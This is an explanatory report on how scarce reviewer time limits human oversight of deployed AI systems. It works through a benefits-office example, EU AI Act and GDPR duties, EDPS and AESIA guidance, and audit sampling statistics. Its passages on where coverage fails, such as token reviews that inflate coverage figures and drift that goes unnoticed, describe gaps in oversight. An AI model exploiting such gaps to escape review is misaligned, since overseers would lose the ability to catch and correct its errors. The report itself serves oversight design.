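# How limited human review capacity constrains the oversight of deployed AI systems

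## What is human review of a deployed AI system, and why does it run short?

Human review of a deployed AI system means people checking its outputs while it is in real use. It differs from the tests developers run before release, which mostly take place in controlled settings and miss some problems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, points out that a model can produce different outputs from the same input, and that real users and settings vary in ways no test reproduces. In some fields the law also requires human oversight, as Article 14 of the EU AI Act does for high-risk systems.

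Organisations rely heavily on people to review the work of AI systems. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed practitioners behind 86 deployed AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task over several steps. Of the 31 who answered a question about checking outputs, 74% relied on people to check whether the outputs were correct. Of the 60 who answered a question about steps, 68% had agents that ran at most ten steps before a person stepped in. These percentages are rough, because few people answered and the answers date from 2025.

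### Reviews and labels

In a review, one person checks one output and judges whether it is right or wrong. A label is the record of that judgement, which the organisation can use later to estimate how often the system errs, or to retrain it. A caseworker who reads a refused benefit claim and agrees with the refusal has done a review, but this produces a label only if the software records the agreement.

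Reviewers can disagree about the right label even when they follow the same written instructions. Koomullil (2026), in *Counting Under Disagreement*, studied 121,070 short texts from US tax filings in which funders state a grant's purpose. A rule-based program and three language models classified every text by whether that purpose was research. Three people then read a sample of 651 using a single written codebook. They agreed on 77% of the texts and had to settle the other 152 together. Swapping one reader's labels for another's changed the estimated total of research money by $3.93 billion, 2.7 times the sampling interval, so the choice of reader affected this estimate more than sampling did. An office can guard against this by having three people judge each output, but each label then takes at least three times as much reading. Koomullil does not count this extra reading when comparing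 ways to spend a review budget.

### Before or after the output takes effect

Some reviews happen before an output takes effect and some afterwards. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the person a "gate" if the system cannot produce an effective output without them, and a "switch" if the system goes ahead by default and the person can stop or change what it does. They count a review as happening beforehand if the person can step in before that particular output takes effect, regardless of how much time has passed. An office that holds a week's decisions until Friday, checks some and then posts the letters is reviewing beforehand, while one that posts each letter at once and opens the file an hour later is reviewing afterwards.

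When there are too few reviewers, claims that must be reviewed before a decision is sent pile up, and claimants notice the wait. If review happens afterwards, the decision letters go out on time, but nothing shows which decisions nobody read.

Baum and Laux treat periodic review after the fact as a way to change the system's future behavior, since the decision under review has already been made. That is a little too strict for benefits decisions, because an office can reopen a wrong refusal and pay the arrears, though it cannot undo the weeks the claimant went without the money.

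### The capacity condition

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the limit on review as an inequality. Let V be the number of outputs that need review in a period, L the reviewer time that one output takes at the required depth, and C the reviewer time available in that period. Full review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C

When the condition fails and reviewers keep to the required depth, the coverage (the share of outputs that a person reviews) is at most C/(VL).

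Suppose an AI system decides 10,000 benefit claims a week, and a proper check of one decision takes 6 minutes. Reviewing every decision would take 1,000 hours a week, which is full-time work for about 27 people on a 37-hour week. If the office has only 20 hours a week for review, it can check 200 decisions. Its coverage is then 2%, and the other 9,800 decisions go out unreviewed.

Those 20 hours, or 200 reviews, are the office's review budget, which is the amount of review available in a period. A budget that the office fixes in advance is a review quota, and it can be a number ("200 a week") or a percentage ("2% of decisions"). At 10,000 claims, both quotas require 200 reviews. At 12,000 claims, the 2% quota requires 240 reviews and takes 24 hours, while the quota of 200 still takes 20.

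The office also needs a selection rule to decide which 200 claims the reviewers see. It might draw claims at random, with a known probability of selecting each one (a random audit), or pick those that a score or risk category marks as most doubtful (targeted review). Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed combine both methods. A second AI model grades its confidence in every response, experts review the low-confidence cases, and the team also randomly samples a percentage of the high-confidence ones.

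Naito describes the capacity condition as an uncalibrated hypothesis. The multiplication itself is hard to dispute, but L and C may vary too much for it to be useful. C falls when reviewers tire. L covers several tasks, which Naito separates into working out what kind of statement an output makes, judging it by the standard for that kind, and doing whatever the judgement requires, such as writing a reasoned rejection. A more accurate model may make judging quicker, but it does not shorten the follow-up work on each output that needs it.

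L is also the easiest term to manipulate. An office with 20 hours can report 100% coverage by opening all 10,000 files for 7.2 seconds each. There is some evidence that decisions get worse when reviewers have less time per case. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion. Once promoted, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average. A coverage figure therefore means little without the time per review.

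### Why reviewer time falls behind

Part of the shortage is deliberate, because organisations often deploy AI systems to reduce human work. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 72% of practitioners gave fewer hours of human work as a reason for deploying an agent. Having people check every output in full would use up much of the time saved. In the benefits example, full review would take fifty times the reviewer hours the office has.

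The rest of the shortage arises because AI systems produce work faster than people can check it, which software developers have felt more than most. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, explains that code review used to keep pace without anyone planning it, because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it, but coding agents now write far faster than anyone reads.

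*Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) describes a maintainer's experience with Apache DataFusion, an open-source data project. The project had about 300 open pull requests (proposed code changes) in summer 2026 and 500 by mid-October. One user account opened 12 in under three hours. Some open requests may be waiting for their authors rather than for reviewers, so 500 probably overstates the review backlog, but the backlog clearly grew. Lamb had believed that anyone who made the effort to contribute was owed a proper review, but could not keep to that once most new requests seemed to come from short prompts to an AI tool.

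AI can also do some of the reviewing, but the survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) provides no evidence that this alone closes the gap. The paper draws on 24 interviews and a survey of 2,590 people at one large software company. Respondents who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume. This is only a correlation, and the most overloaded teams may well be the ones that turn to AI review first. Osmani does find that having AI tools sort the queue of incoming changes has changed how the working day goes.

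Hiring more reviewers may delay a shortfall without preventing it. Suppose the load V × L grows by a fixed percentage g each year while capacity C stays constant, starting at s times the load. Naito shows that the load overtakes capacity after ln(s)/ln(1 + g) years. Doubling the reviewers doubles s, which adds only ln(2)/ln(1 + g) years, or 2.6 years at 30% annual growth. Hiring the same number of new reviewers every year also only delays the shortfall, because a quantity that compounds eventually passes one that grows linearly.

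How far this applies depends on who controls V. Naito is writing about fields such as patents and peer review, where anyone may submit and AI makes submitting easy, and explicitly excludes a hospital whose staff read the scans of their own patients. A benefits office falls between these cases. It cannot choose how many people apply, but a claimant has little reason to file hundreds of claims.

Some proposals would use the review budget, C, to limit V. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that organisations set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and period. If the load exceeds this limit, they must slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. The benefits office in the example has no such rule, so every extra claim reduces its coverage.

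### Correcting errors and measuring them

Whether 2% is too little depends on what the reviews are for. Reviews can correct individual errors, so that a claimant gets the right payment, or measure how well the system works across all its decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between real-time and systemic oversight. A radiologist who fixes an AI-written report for one patient is doing real-time oversight. Systemic oversight includes a developer tracking results over many cases and retraining the model when they get worse.

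A review budget can be large enough to estimate the error rate but too small to correct most of the errors. Suppose 500 of the week's 10,000 benefit decisions are wrong. A random audit of 200 will contain about 10 of them. If the reviewers recognise all 10, the office can estimate that around 5% of decisions are wrong, but it has corrected only 10 of the 500 errors. If it instead uses the 200 reviews on the claims that look most doubtful and finds 100 errors, it corrects ten times as many, though it can infer very little about the other 9,800 decisions from that 50% error rate because it chose the claims for looking wrong.

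The review budget can also be too small for measurement alone. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) notes that deployed models often have very low defect rates, which makes plain random sampling inefficient. If only 10 of the 10,000 decisions were wrong, a random sample of 200 would contain none of them in most weeks. Using the same 200 reviews on claims flagged by a good score could correct all 10, if the flagged claims happened to include them.

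The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does both jobs, at very different scales, for Universal Credit, a benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. Neither job is a check on an AI system, but the same arithmetic applies. For measurement, DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026) describes a random sample of 3,998 claims, or 0.07% of the total. From this sample, DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that 24 in 100 claims were paid at the wrong amount and that overpayments came to 8.5% of spending. The sample is limited even for this purpose, since the fall in the overpayment rate from 9.5% a year earlier was not statistically significant.

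The sample is far too small to serve as a way of correcting errors. At 24 in 100, it contained roughly 960 wrong claims, while the whole caseload held about 1.4 million, an estimate based on the sample's rounded 0.07% share of all claims. DWP runs a separate programme to correct errors. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) gives a target of 5,930 full-time reviewing staff and reports 923,630 reviews in the financial year 2024 to 2025, about 230 times the size of the sample. The reviewers found 187,800 incorrect claims, 20% of those they reviewed.

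That 20% is a poor guide to the whole caseload. In the programme's first year the figure was 32%, on only 24,180 reviews, and it fell as the programme grew. Claims may have become more accurate, or reviewers may have started with the worst cases and moved on to more ordinary ones. The programme's own counts are not enough to tell which, and a random sample is needed. DWP used one to assess a machine learning model that flags risky requests for advance payments of Universal Credit. According to *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, by the UK's public spending auditor, the NAO, the department found the model about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a randomised control group. It could not have made that comparison from the flagged cases alone.

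### What can change after the budget is set

An office sets its review budget for the system it has at the time, and three things can change afterwards.

The deployment can change. For example, the benefits office might extend its system to a second region, increasing the number of claims from 10,000 a week to 15,000. According to Rao and colleagues, one barrier practitioners describe is the difficulty of scaling up human monitoring during such rollouts.

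The inputs to a system can change, and so can the right answers to them. For example, DWP had to drop an error estimate that relied on Winter Fuel Payment following automatically from another benefit, Pension Credit, after new rules ended that link.

The model's behaviour can change too. A newer version can break a workflow that engineers built around the old one, which led one team interviewed by Pan and colleagues to keep legacy models running alongside the new.

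Drift is change over time in a system's inputs, in the right answers to them, or in the system's own behaviour. Adding a second region changes V immediately, but drift may leave V, L and C unchanged. In that case, the office keeps making its 200 reviews and reporting 2% coverage while the number of wrong decisions rises.

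## How much human review does the law require?

Laws on AI rarely specify how many outputs a person must check. The EU AI Act does so for one narrow use, recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. For other high-risk systems, it requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, but leaves the amount of review to the organisations that build and use it. Data protection law instead imposes duties for each significant decision made without meaningful human involvement, so reviewing a sample of decisions does not remove those duties for the rest.

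### Which systems the AI Act covers, and from when

The Act's oversight duties apply to two groups of high-risk systems. The first group is systems with uses listed in Annex III, which include deciding who is eligible for public benefits, so the benefits office in the earlier example would be covered if it were in the EU. The second is AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If the office buys its system from a software company, the company is the provider and the office is the deployer.

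These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. Lawmakers delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Systems already on the market when the duties start get a grace period, which lasts until their design changes significantly. The provider can keep selling units of the same type and model during that time. The benefits office could double the number of claims its system handles and keep the grace period, because an increase in claims does not change the design. For systems meant for public authorities, the Act as passed in 2024 also set a final deadline of 2 August 2030.

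### What overseers must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build a measure into the system, such as a screen that shows the reasons for each refusal, or specify one for the deployer to carry out, such as a second look at certain refusals.

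Under the fourth paragraph, the system must enable its overseers to understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Finally, they must be able to disregard or reverse an output "in any particular situation" and to stop the system safely.

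None of these abilities requires a particular number of reviews. Caseworkers could have all of them whether the office gave them 20 hours a week for review or 1,000. But a caseworker who spends only 7.2 seconds on each file, as in the earlier example of reviewing every case in 20 hours a week, can hardly interpret what is in it. Article 14 therefore seems to rule out very short reviews, although it sets no minimum time.

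The exception is in the fifth paragraph, on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of names. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rule therefore sets both which matches need review and the minimum number of reviews for each. If a deployer wants to act on 300 matches a week, it needs at least 600 checks, which take 60 hours at 6 minutes each. Acting on 600 matches would take 120 hours, so a deployer with only 60 hours of reviewer time could act on only half of them. Review capacity limits how much this deployer can use the system, whereas the benefits office can keep sending out decisions that nobody has read. EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

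### How deployers must staff and monitor

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the consolidated law, shows that the 2026 amendments left this wording unchanged. The first three requirements describe the individual reviewer. Only "support" could plausibly cover having enough colleagues or hours, and the Article does not define it. The Article also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the oversight measures the provider has specified.

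The provider's instructions can still set a binding amount of review, because deployers must use the system in accordance with them. The wording determines whether that amount grows with the caseload. Suppose the instructions require a caseworker to confirm every refusal before the letter goes out, and the office refuses 3,000 of its 10,000 weekly claims. At 6 minutes each, that takes 300 hours a week, fifteen times what the office has. If claims rise to 15,000 and the refusal rate stays the same, it takes 450 hours. An instruction to review 200 decisions a week would take 20 hours at either volume.

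Providers have a commercial reason to specify little human review, because a system that needs 300 hours of checking a week is harder to sell. But a provider that specifies too little may violate Article 14, which requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the risks.

Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system using those instructions. If the office has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend the system. The Article does not list extra review as an alternative. Whether the office has such a reason depends partly on how much it reviews. If random audits of 200 decisions usually find about 10 errors and one finds 40, the office has grounds to act. An office that reviews nothing may not learn of the problem until people complain.

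Deployers must keep any system logs they control for at least six months. An office that discovers a fault in June can then review decisions made since December, if it has enough reviewers.

### Monitoring after sale

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that it can evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. One of these, set out in Article 14, is that people can oversee the system effectively, so the provider must keep checking that they can. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring someone to notice that a review quota has become too small.

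The Article requires only that the monitoring be proportionate to the technology and its risks, and sets no sample size or interval between checks. The monitoring also depends on labels that the provider may not have. The software company can see from its logs that its system refused 3,000 claims last week, but it cannot see how many refusals were wrong unless someone reviewed them. The Article allows for data from deployers, so in practice the provider's monitoring may depend on the office's 200 reviews.

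The Act originally empowered the Commission to impose a common template for monitoring plans, which could have included rules on sampling. The 2026 regulation removed that power in order to give providers more flexibility. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 72 is in the ninth, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it has little to apply to so far, because the postponed sections contain both the rules that classify a system as high-risk and the requirements that providers must monitor their systems against.

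### When a changed system counts as new

Under the Act, a system that is substantially modified after its release counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment, the formal check that it meets the requirements. Recital 128, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, says a modification is substantial if it may affect the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Its examples are a new operating system and a new software architecture. The recital exempts changes that result from a system's continued learning in use if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them.

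This rule would cover only some of the changes that can make a review quota too small. If the benefits office extends its system to a second region and claims rise from 10,000 to 15,000, the software and its purpose stay the same, so this is probably not a substantial modification. An influx of self-employed claimants whom the system handles badly would probably not count either. Replacing the underlying model with a newer version could well count if the original assessment did not provide for it.

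Even then, the new assessment is about whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider would have to show again that people can oversee the system effectively, and might change its instructions as a result. The rule does not directly require the office to change its figure of 200 reviews a week.

### Guidelines and standards still to come

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which explain which systems count as high-risk, announce further guidelines on how to meet the Act's requirements. Such guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

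Technical standards carry more weight, because the law presumes that a system meets a requirement if it conforms to the corresponding harmonised standard, meaning one listed for that purpose in the Official Journal. DIN, the German standards body, published a draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. By 21 October, only one of the AI standards had been published, according to the European Parliament's timeline, and it covers quality management. The European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC (2025), have adopted a temporary procedure that lets an AI standard skip the final vote if the comment stage goes well. If they use it for the oversight draft, the standard could arrive sooner than usual.

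The standard may still not set a numerical rate of human review. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, in any sector. A benefits office deciding how many caseworkers to assign is therefore not the main audience. With every sector covered, it is also hard to see what single rate would suit both benefit claims and insulin pumps.

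### The European Data Protection Supervisor's checklist

One official document, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, does mention a percentage. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, issued it in May 2026. The institutions can use it to assess how mature their oversight is. The checklist is not binding, and the EDPS states that it is not a formal compliance tool and does not determine when the law requires oversight.

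Two of its items concern the amount of review. Each operator should have a maximum workload per shift, though the EDPS gives no figure. The institution should also sample and analyse its decision logs at a defined rate, "e.g., 10% of the total", and include different outcomes, such as approvals and refusals.

A review percentage and a cap on each reviewer's workload work best together. For the benefits office, 10% would mean 1,000 decisions a week, or 100 hours at 6 minutes each. If the office also capped each reviewer at 50 decisions per shift, it would need 20 review shifts a week, and 30 if claims rose to 15,000. Without the cap, the office could review all 1,000 decisions in its existing 20 hours by spending 72 seconds on each. If it had only the cap, it could keep doing 200 careful reviews a week while the number of claims grew. The 10% is only an example, and what reviewers can detect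 with a sample of that size depends on how many decisions there are and how rare the errors are.

The 10% in the EDPS checklist applies to audits of decision logs after the decisions are made, not to oversight of the decisions themselves. The EDPS also suggests that more than one person should independently oversee decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, such as the withdrawal of funds. If the benefits office applied that to all 10,000 claims, it would need 2,000 hours a week, a hundred times what it has. The two items are compatible if the 10% audit is done in addition to the checks on individual decisions, so an office that does only the audit follows only the less demanding of the two.

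The EDPS also says that an institution should re-evaluate its oversight protocol whenever it updates the system, because a change in the system's logic can make the operators' earlier training obsolete. This goes further than the AI Act's rule on substantial modification, since it applies to every update and concerns the oversight itself. But the EDPS doesn't include a similar item for a rise in volume or a change in the incoming cases. An institution might notice those through the performance measures the EDPS recommends, which include the error detection rate and how often operators override the system.

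In the EDPS's view, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm has a design fault, and the institution should not put it into production until it has dealt with the risks, so adding reviewers is not always the right response to errors. The checklist does not define "frequent", so it is unclear whether the 5% error rate in the benefits example would count. A low rate of intervention can mean that the system is accurate or that the reviewers are missing its mistakes. The EDPS suggests planting artificial errors among the cases and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond, which helps to tell the two apart.

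The checklist builds on a longer EDPS paper, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which is more openly critical of sampling. The EDPS accepts that checking every decision in real time is often impractical in high-volume work such as welfare. But it objects that sampling happens afterwards, when a wrong decision may already have done harm, and that errors affecting people outside the sample can go unnoticed, especially if the system performs worse for their group. It therefore recommends representative samples, with higher sampling rates where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

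### Laws that look at each decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented to it, or if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision.

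Suppose a lender uses AI to decide 10,000 loan applications a week and has staff review 200 of them before the decision goes out. The other 9,800 decisions are still solely automated. The lender needs one of the exceptions to make them, and it must have a person review the decision for any of those applicants who asks. The amount of review the law requires for these decisions therefore depends on how many applicants ask, and the lender cannot reduce it by choosing a smaller sample. If 300 ask in a week and each case takes 6 minutes, the lender needs 30 hours of staff time, and it normally has a month to respond.

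In guidelines finalised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is more than a token gesture and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. In its 2025 paper, the EDPS similarly recommends that organisations treat a system as automated by default if staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

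The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Organisations must consider, among other things, how far they reached the decision by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The new articles allow more solely automated decisions than the EU's GDPR does, but set tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. People affected by a significant automated decision can still obtain human intervention and contest it. The articles do not set a number of reviews or a minimum time for each, but ministers could add such figures through regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

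California's privacy regulations specify more of what the reviewer has to do. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those on jobs or loans. A business is outside these rules if a person is involved in the decision, meaning that the person knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with duties that include giving notice and, in many cases, letting people opt out.

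Two of the three conditions resemble the abilities in Article 14 of the AI Act. The other requires the reviewer to actually review and analyse the output for each decision that the business wants to keep outside the rules. An employer that screens 10,000 applications and analyses 200 has human involvement in 200. The definition sets no minimum time, so an employer could try to cover the rest with very quick checks, but it would then have to argue that a few seconds amounts to analysis.

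### Does "effective" oversight imply enough staff and time?

Whether 200 reviews out of 10,000 are enough under the AI Act depends largely on what "effectively" means in Article 14. An "abilities" reading requires only that the people who oversee a system can understand it, question it and stop it, so reviewing a sample is acceptable. A "resources" reading also requires enough people with enough time to catch a reasonable share of the harmful errors.

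The wording of Article 14 favours the abilities reading. The provider must design the system so that people "can" oversee it, and must enable them to do what the fourth paragraph lists. A provider controls its software and instructions, but not how many caseworkers a customer employs. The two-person rule for biometric identification also supports this reading. Lawmakers explicitly required a human check of every output before anyone acts on it for only one kind of system, which suggests that the general duty does not require something similar for all the others.

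Non-binding guidance from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, gives this some support. Its *Human oversight guideline* (2025) says that human intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases neither possible nor desirable. One of its worked examples, an automatic system for granting aid to families, is close to the benefits office. The staff responsible receive details of each decision, along with information on how accurate the system's predictions are and how consistently it treats similar families. They can learn a good deal about the system from this without reopening every file. According to the guideline, though, the less oversight a person can exercise, the more demanding the other checks must be.

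The resources reading relies more on the purpose of oversight. Article 14 aims to prevent or minimise risks to people, and a caseworker's ability to reverse a wrong refusal does not help a claimant whose file the caseworker never opens. The overseer must be able to override the system "in any particular situation", yet at 2% coverage, 9,800 cases a week get no review. The measures must also be commensurate with the risks and the context of use, which is difficult to judge without considering how much review takes place. AESIA's guide also has an example that supports this reading. It describes an insulin pump that proposes a wrong dose because of a faulty reading, with no doctor supervising, and concludes that control has passed completely to the machine. Fully training a doctor to override the pump would not have helped if the doctor was absent.

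The EDPS's 2025 paper leans towards the resources reading, although it disclaims any legal interpretation. It defines effective oversight as involvement that has a tangible positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm, and recommends that organisations give reviewers appropriate and sufficient time. It also adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research: the means to intervene, access to relevant information, the authority to override, and intentions that fit the role. None of these concerns the number of reviewers, so even this paper does not specify how much review is enough.

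Its case histories show how overseers can have the formal power to intervene but lack the conditions to use it. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the category, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some managers discouraged overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review, under performance targets that rewarded volume. These cases are good evidence that legal authority to override is not enough, but weaker evidence that adding staff would have been enough, because management was also working against the reviewers in both cases.

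The Polish advisers arguably fail the abilities reading as well, since people without training or guidelines are poorly placed to understand a system or interpret its output. Both readings rule out reviews so short that the reviewer cannot understand the file. They differ on coverage, since a well-trained team with adequate time for each of its 200 reviews would satisfy the abilities reading but might fail the resources reading.

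Most plausibly, the abilities reading fits Article 14, which is addressed to providers, and the resources reading fits best with Article 26, which is addressed to deployers. Article 26 requires deployers to give reviewers "necessary support", which can naturally be read to include enough time and colleagues. The deployer's freedom to organise its own resources counts against this reading, but that freedom exists for carrying out the provider's oversight measures, so it is hard to see how it could justify having too few reviewers to carry them out. No court can settle the question for a while, because the duties start in December 2027 at the earliest.

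The difference between the two readings matters most when conditions change. If claims rise to 15,000 and the office still makes 200 reviews, its coverage falls from 2% to 1.3%. On the abilities reading, this is not a problem, because the reviewers' abilities have not changed. On the resources reading, the office would have to justify the lower coverage. Since the Act gives no percentage, the office would need to show what 200 reviews can still find.

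## What can a fixed number of reviews reveal?

The benefits office reviews 200 of its 10,000 weekly decisions. If it picks them at random, it can calculate in advance how likely it is to see an error, how precisely it can estimate the error rate and how often it would notice a rise. We assume for now that the error rate is the same every week and that reviewers recognise every error they see. The results hold only for random audits.

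Random audits matter most where people no longer see the outputs in their routine work. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers letting AI report normal X-rays without a radiologist. Hospitals would then lose their usual way of finding discrepancies, so the paper suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the AI classed as normal.

### The chance of seeing an error

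If a share p of decisions is wrong, a decision drawn at random is right with probability 1 − p. All n reviewed decisions are right with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With 200 reviews a week and a 5% error rate, the office is almost certain to see an error each week. At a 1% rate, it sees an error in 87% of weeks, and at 0.1%, in only 18%.

Suppose the system wrongly refuses people who have recently changed their name, and that these refusals make up 0.1% of decisions, or 10 a week. The office needs 2,995 reviews to have a 95% chance of seeing even one of them, and that many reviews take 15 weeks. By then the system has wrongly refused about 150 people, and a reviewer who sees a single case may assume it is an isolated error.

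Estimating how often a rare error happens takes more reviews than seeing it once. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) point out in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that the number of labels needed for a given relative precision is inversely proportional to the failure rate. The office would need about 750 reviews to estimate a 2% error rate to within half its value, and about 15,000 to do the same for a 0.1% rate.

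Their example is a language model fine-tuned to write a secure comparison of two secret tokens. It fails when it writes a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information. In 2,000 runs, neither the original model nor the fine-tuned one typically failed even once. Finding out whether fine-tuning had made failures rarer took a few hundred thousand runs, which was feasible only because a program could label each one.

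Reichherzer and colleagues also propose a method that needs fewer samples. They adjust the model's output probabilities until failures become common, measure the failure rate there, and extrapolate back to the unadjusted model. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate they measured directly. But the method requires the model's full output probabilities from before and after fine-tuning, which a developer has but an office that buys a finished system usually does not.

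### What a week without errors shows

If the office finds no errors in 200 reviews, the error rate may still be well above zero. To see how high it could be, the office can look for the rate at which a clean sample would happen only 5% of the time. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* sets out this calculation for small clinical studies. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives an upper limit of

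p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 200, the limit is 1.49%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is close to 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule for samples of more than 30 as a reminder to surgeons who reported no complications.

If reviewers find no errors in a week, the office can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1.5%, which still allows up to 150 wrong decisions among the week's 10,000. The same rule applies to tests of AI models before release. Reichherzer and colleagues mention a study that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs, which is consistent with a rate of up to 0.11%, or about one run in 930.

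The most common formula for error bars fails in this situation. It estimates the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, as √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the error rate in a sample of n reviews. When p̂ is zero, so is the standard error, which wrongly suggests certainty. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small evaluations and found that the formula's intervals were too narrow even with 100 data points, when nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which works in small samples, or a Bayesian one. If the office finds 4 errors in 200 reviews, the Wilson interval for its error rate runs from 0.8% to 5.0%.

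These intervals also assume that the reviews are independent. Suppose the office saves time by reviewing 20 batches of 10 claims, with each batch drawn from a single local branch, and errors tend to cluster by branch. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between claims in the same batch, the 200 reviews give about as much precision as 105 independent ones.

A clean sample becomes weaker evidence as errors become rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures this by comparing how likely a clean result is under two possible error rates. If the office wants to know whether its error rate is 1% or 0.5%, a clean week is useful evidence because it is 2.7 times as likely at the lower rate. But a clean week is only 1.1 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it provides almost no evidence about which of those rates is correct. When errors are this rare, an observed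 error can be more informative than a clean sample.

Kaur writes about safety benchmarks, whose prompts may not resemble what users ask. A random audit avoids that problem because it samples the office's live decisions, but the sample can still be too small. Ruling out a 1% error rate with 95% confidence takes 299 reviews with no errors found, so a week of 200 error-free reviews is not enough.

### A number or a percentage?

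None of these formulas includes the total number of decisions. The same is true of the formula for a target precision. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the number of human labels that a random audit needs as

n = θ(1 − θ)/τ²

where θ is the rate to be estimated and τ is the standard error the auditor will accept. For an error rate of 2% and a standard error of one percentage point, n is 196, whether the office decides 10,000 claims or a million.

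This is an approximation, because sampling without replacement shrinks the remaining population. The exact standard error is √((N − n)/(N − 1)) times as large, where N is the number of decisions. That makes it 1% smaller for 200 reviews out of 10,000 decisions, and the difference is negligible for 200 out of a million. A review quota set as a percentage therefore gives very different results at different volumes. The table compares the 10% that the EDPS offers as an example with the office's 200 reviews, at 6 minutes each.

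| Decisions a week | Reviews | Hours | Chance of seeing an error type with a 0.1% rate | Upper limit after a clean week | 95% interval if 2% of reviews find an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 10 | 10% | 3% | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| 10,000 | 200 (2%) | 20 | 18% | 1.5% | 0.8% to 5.0% |
| 100,000 | 200 (0.2%) | 20 | 18% | 1.5% | 0.8% to 5.0% |
| 100,000 | 10,000 (10%) | 1,000 | over 99.9% | 0.03% | 1.7% to 2.3% |

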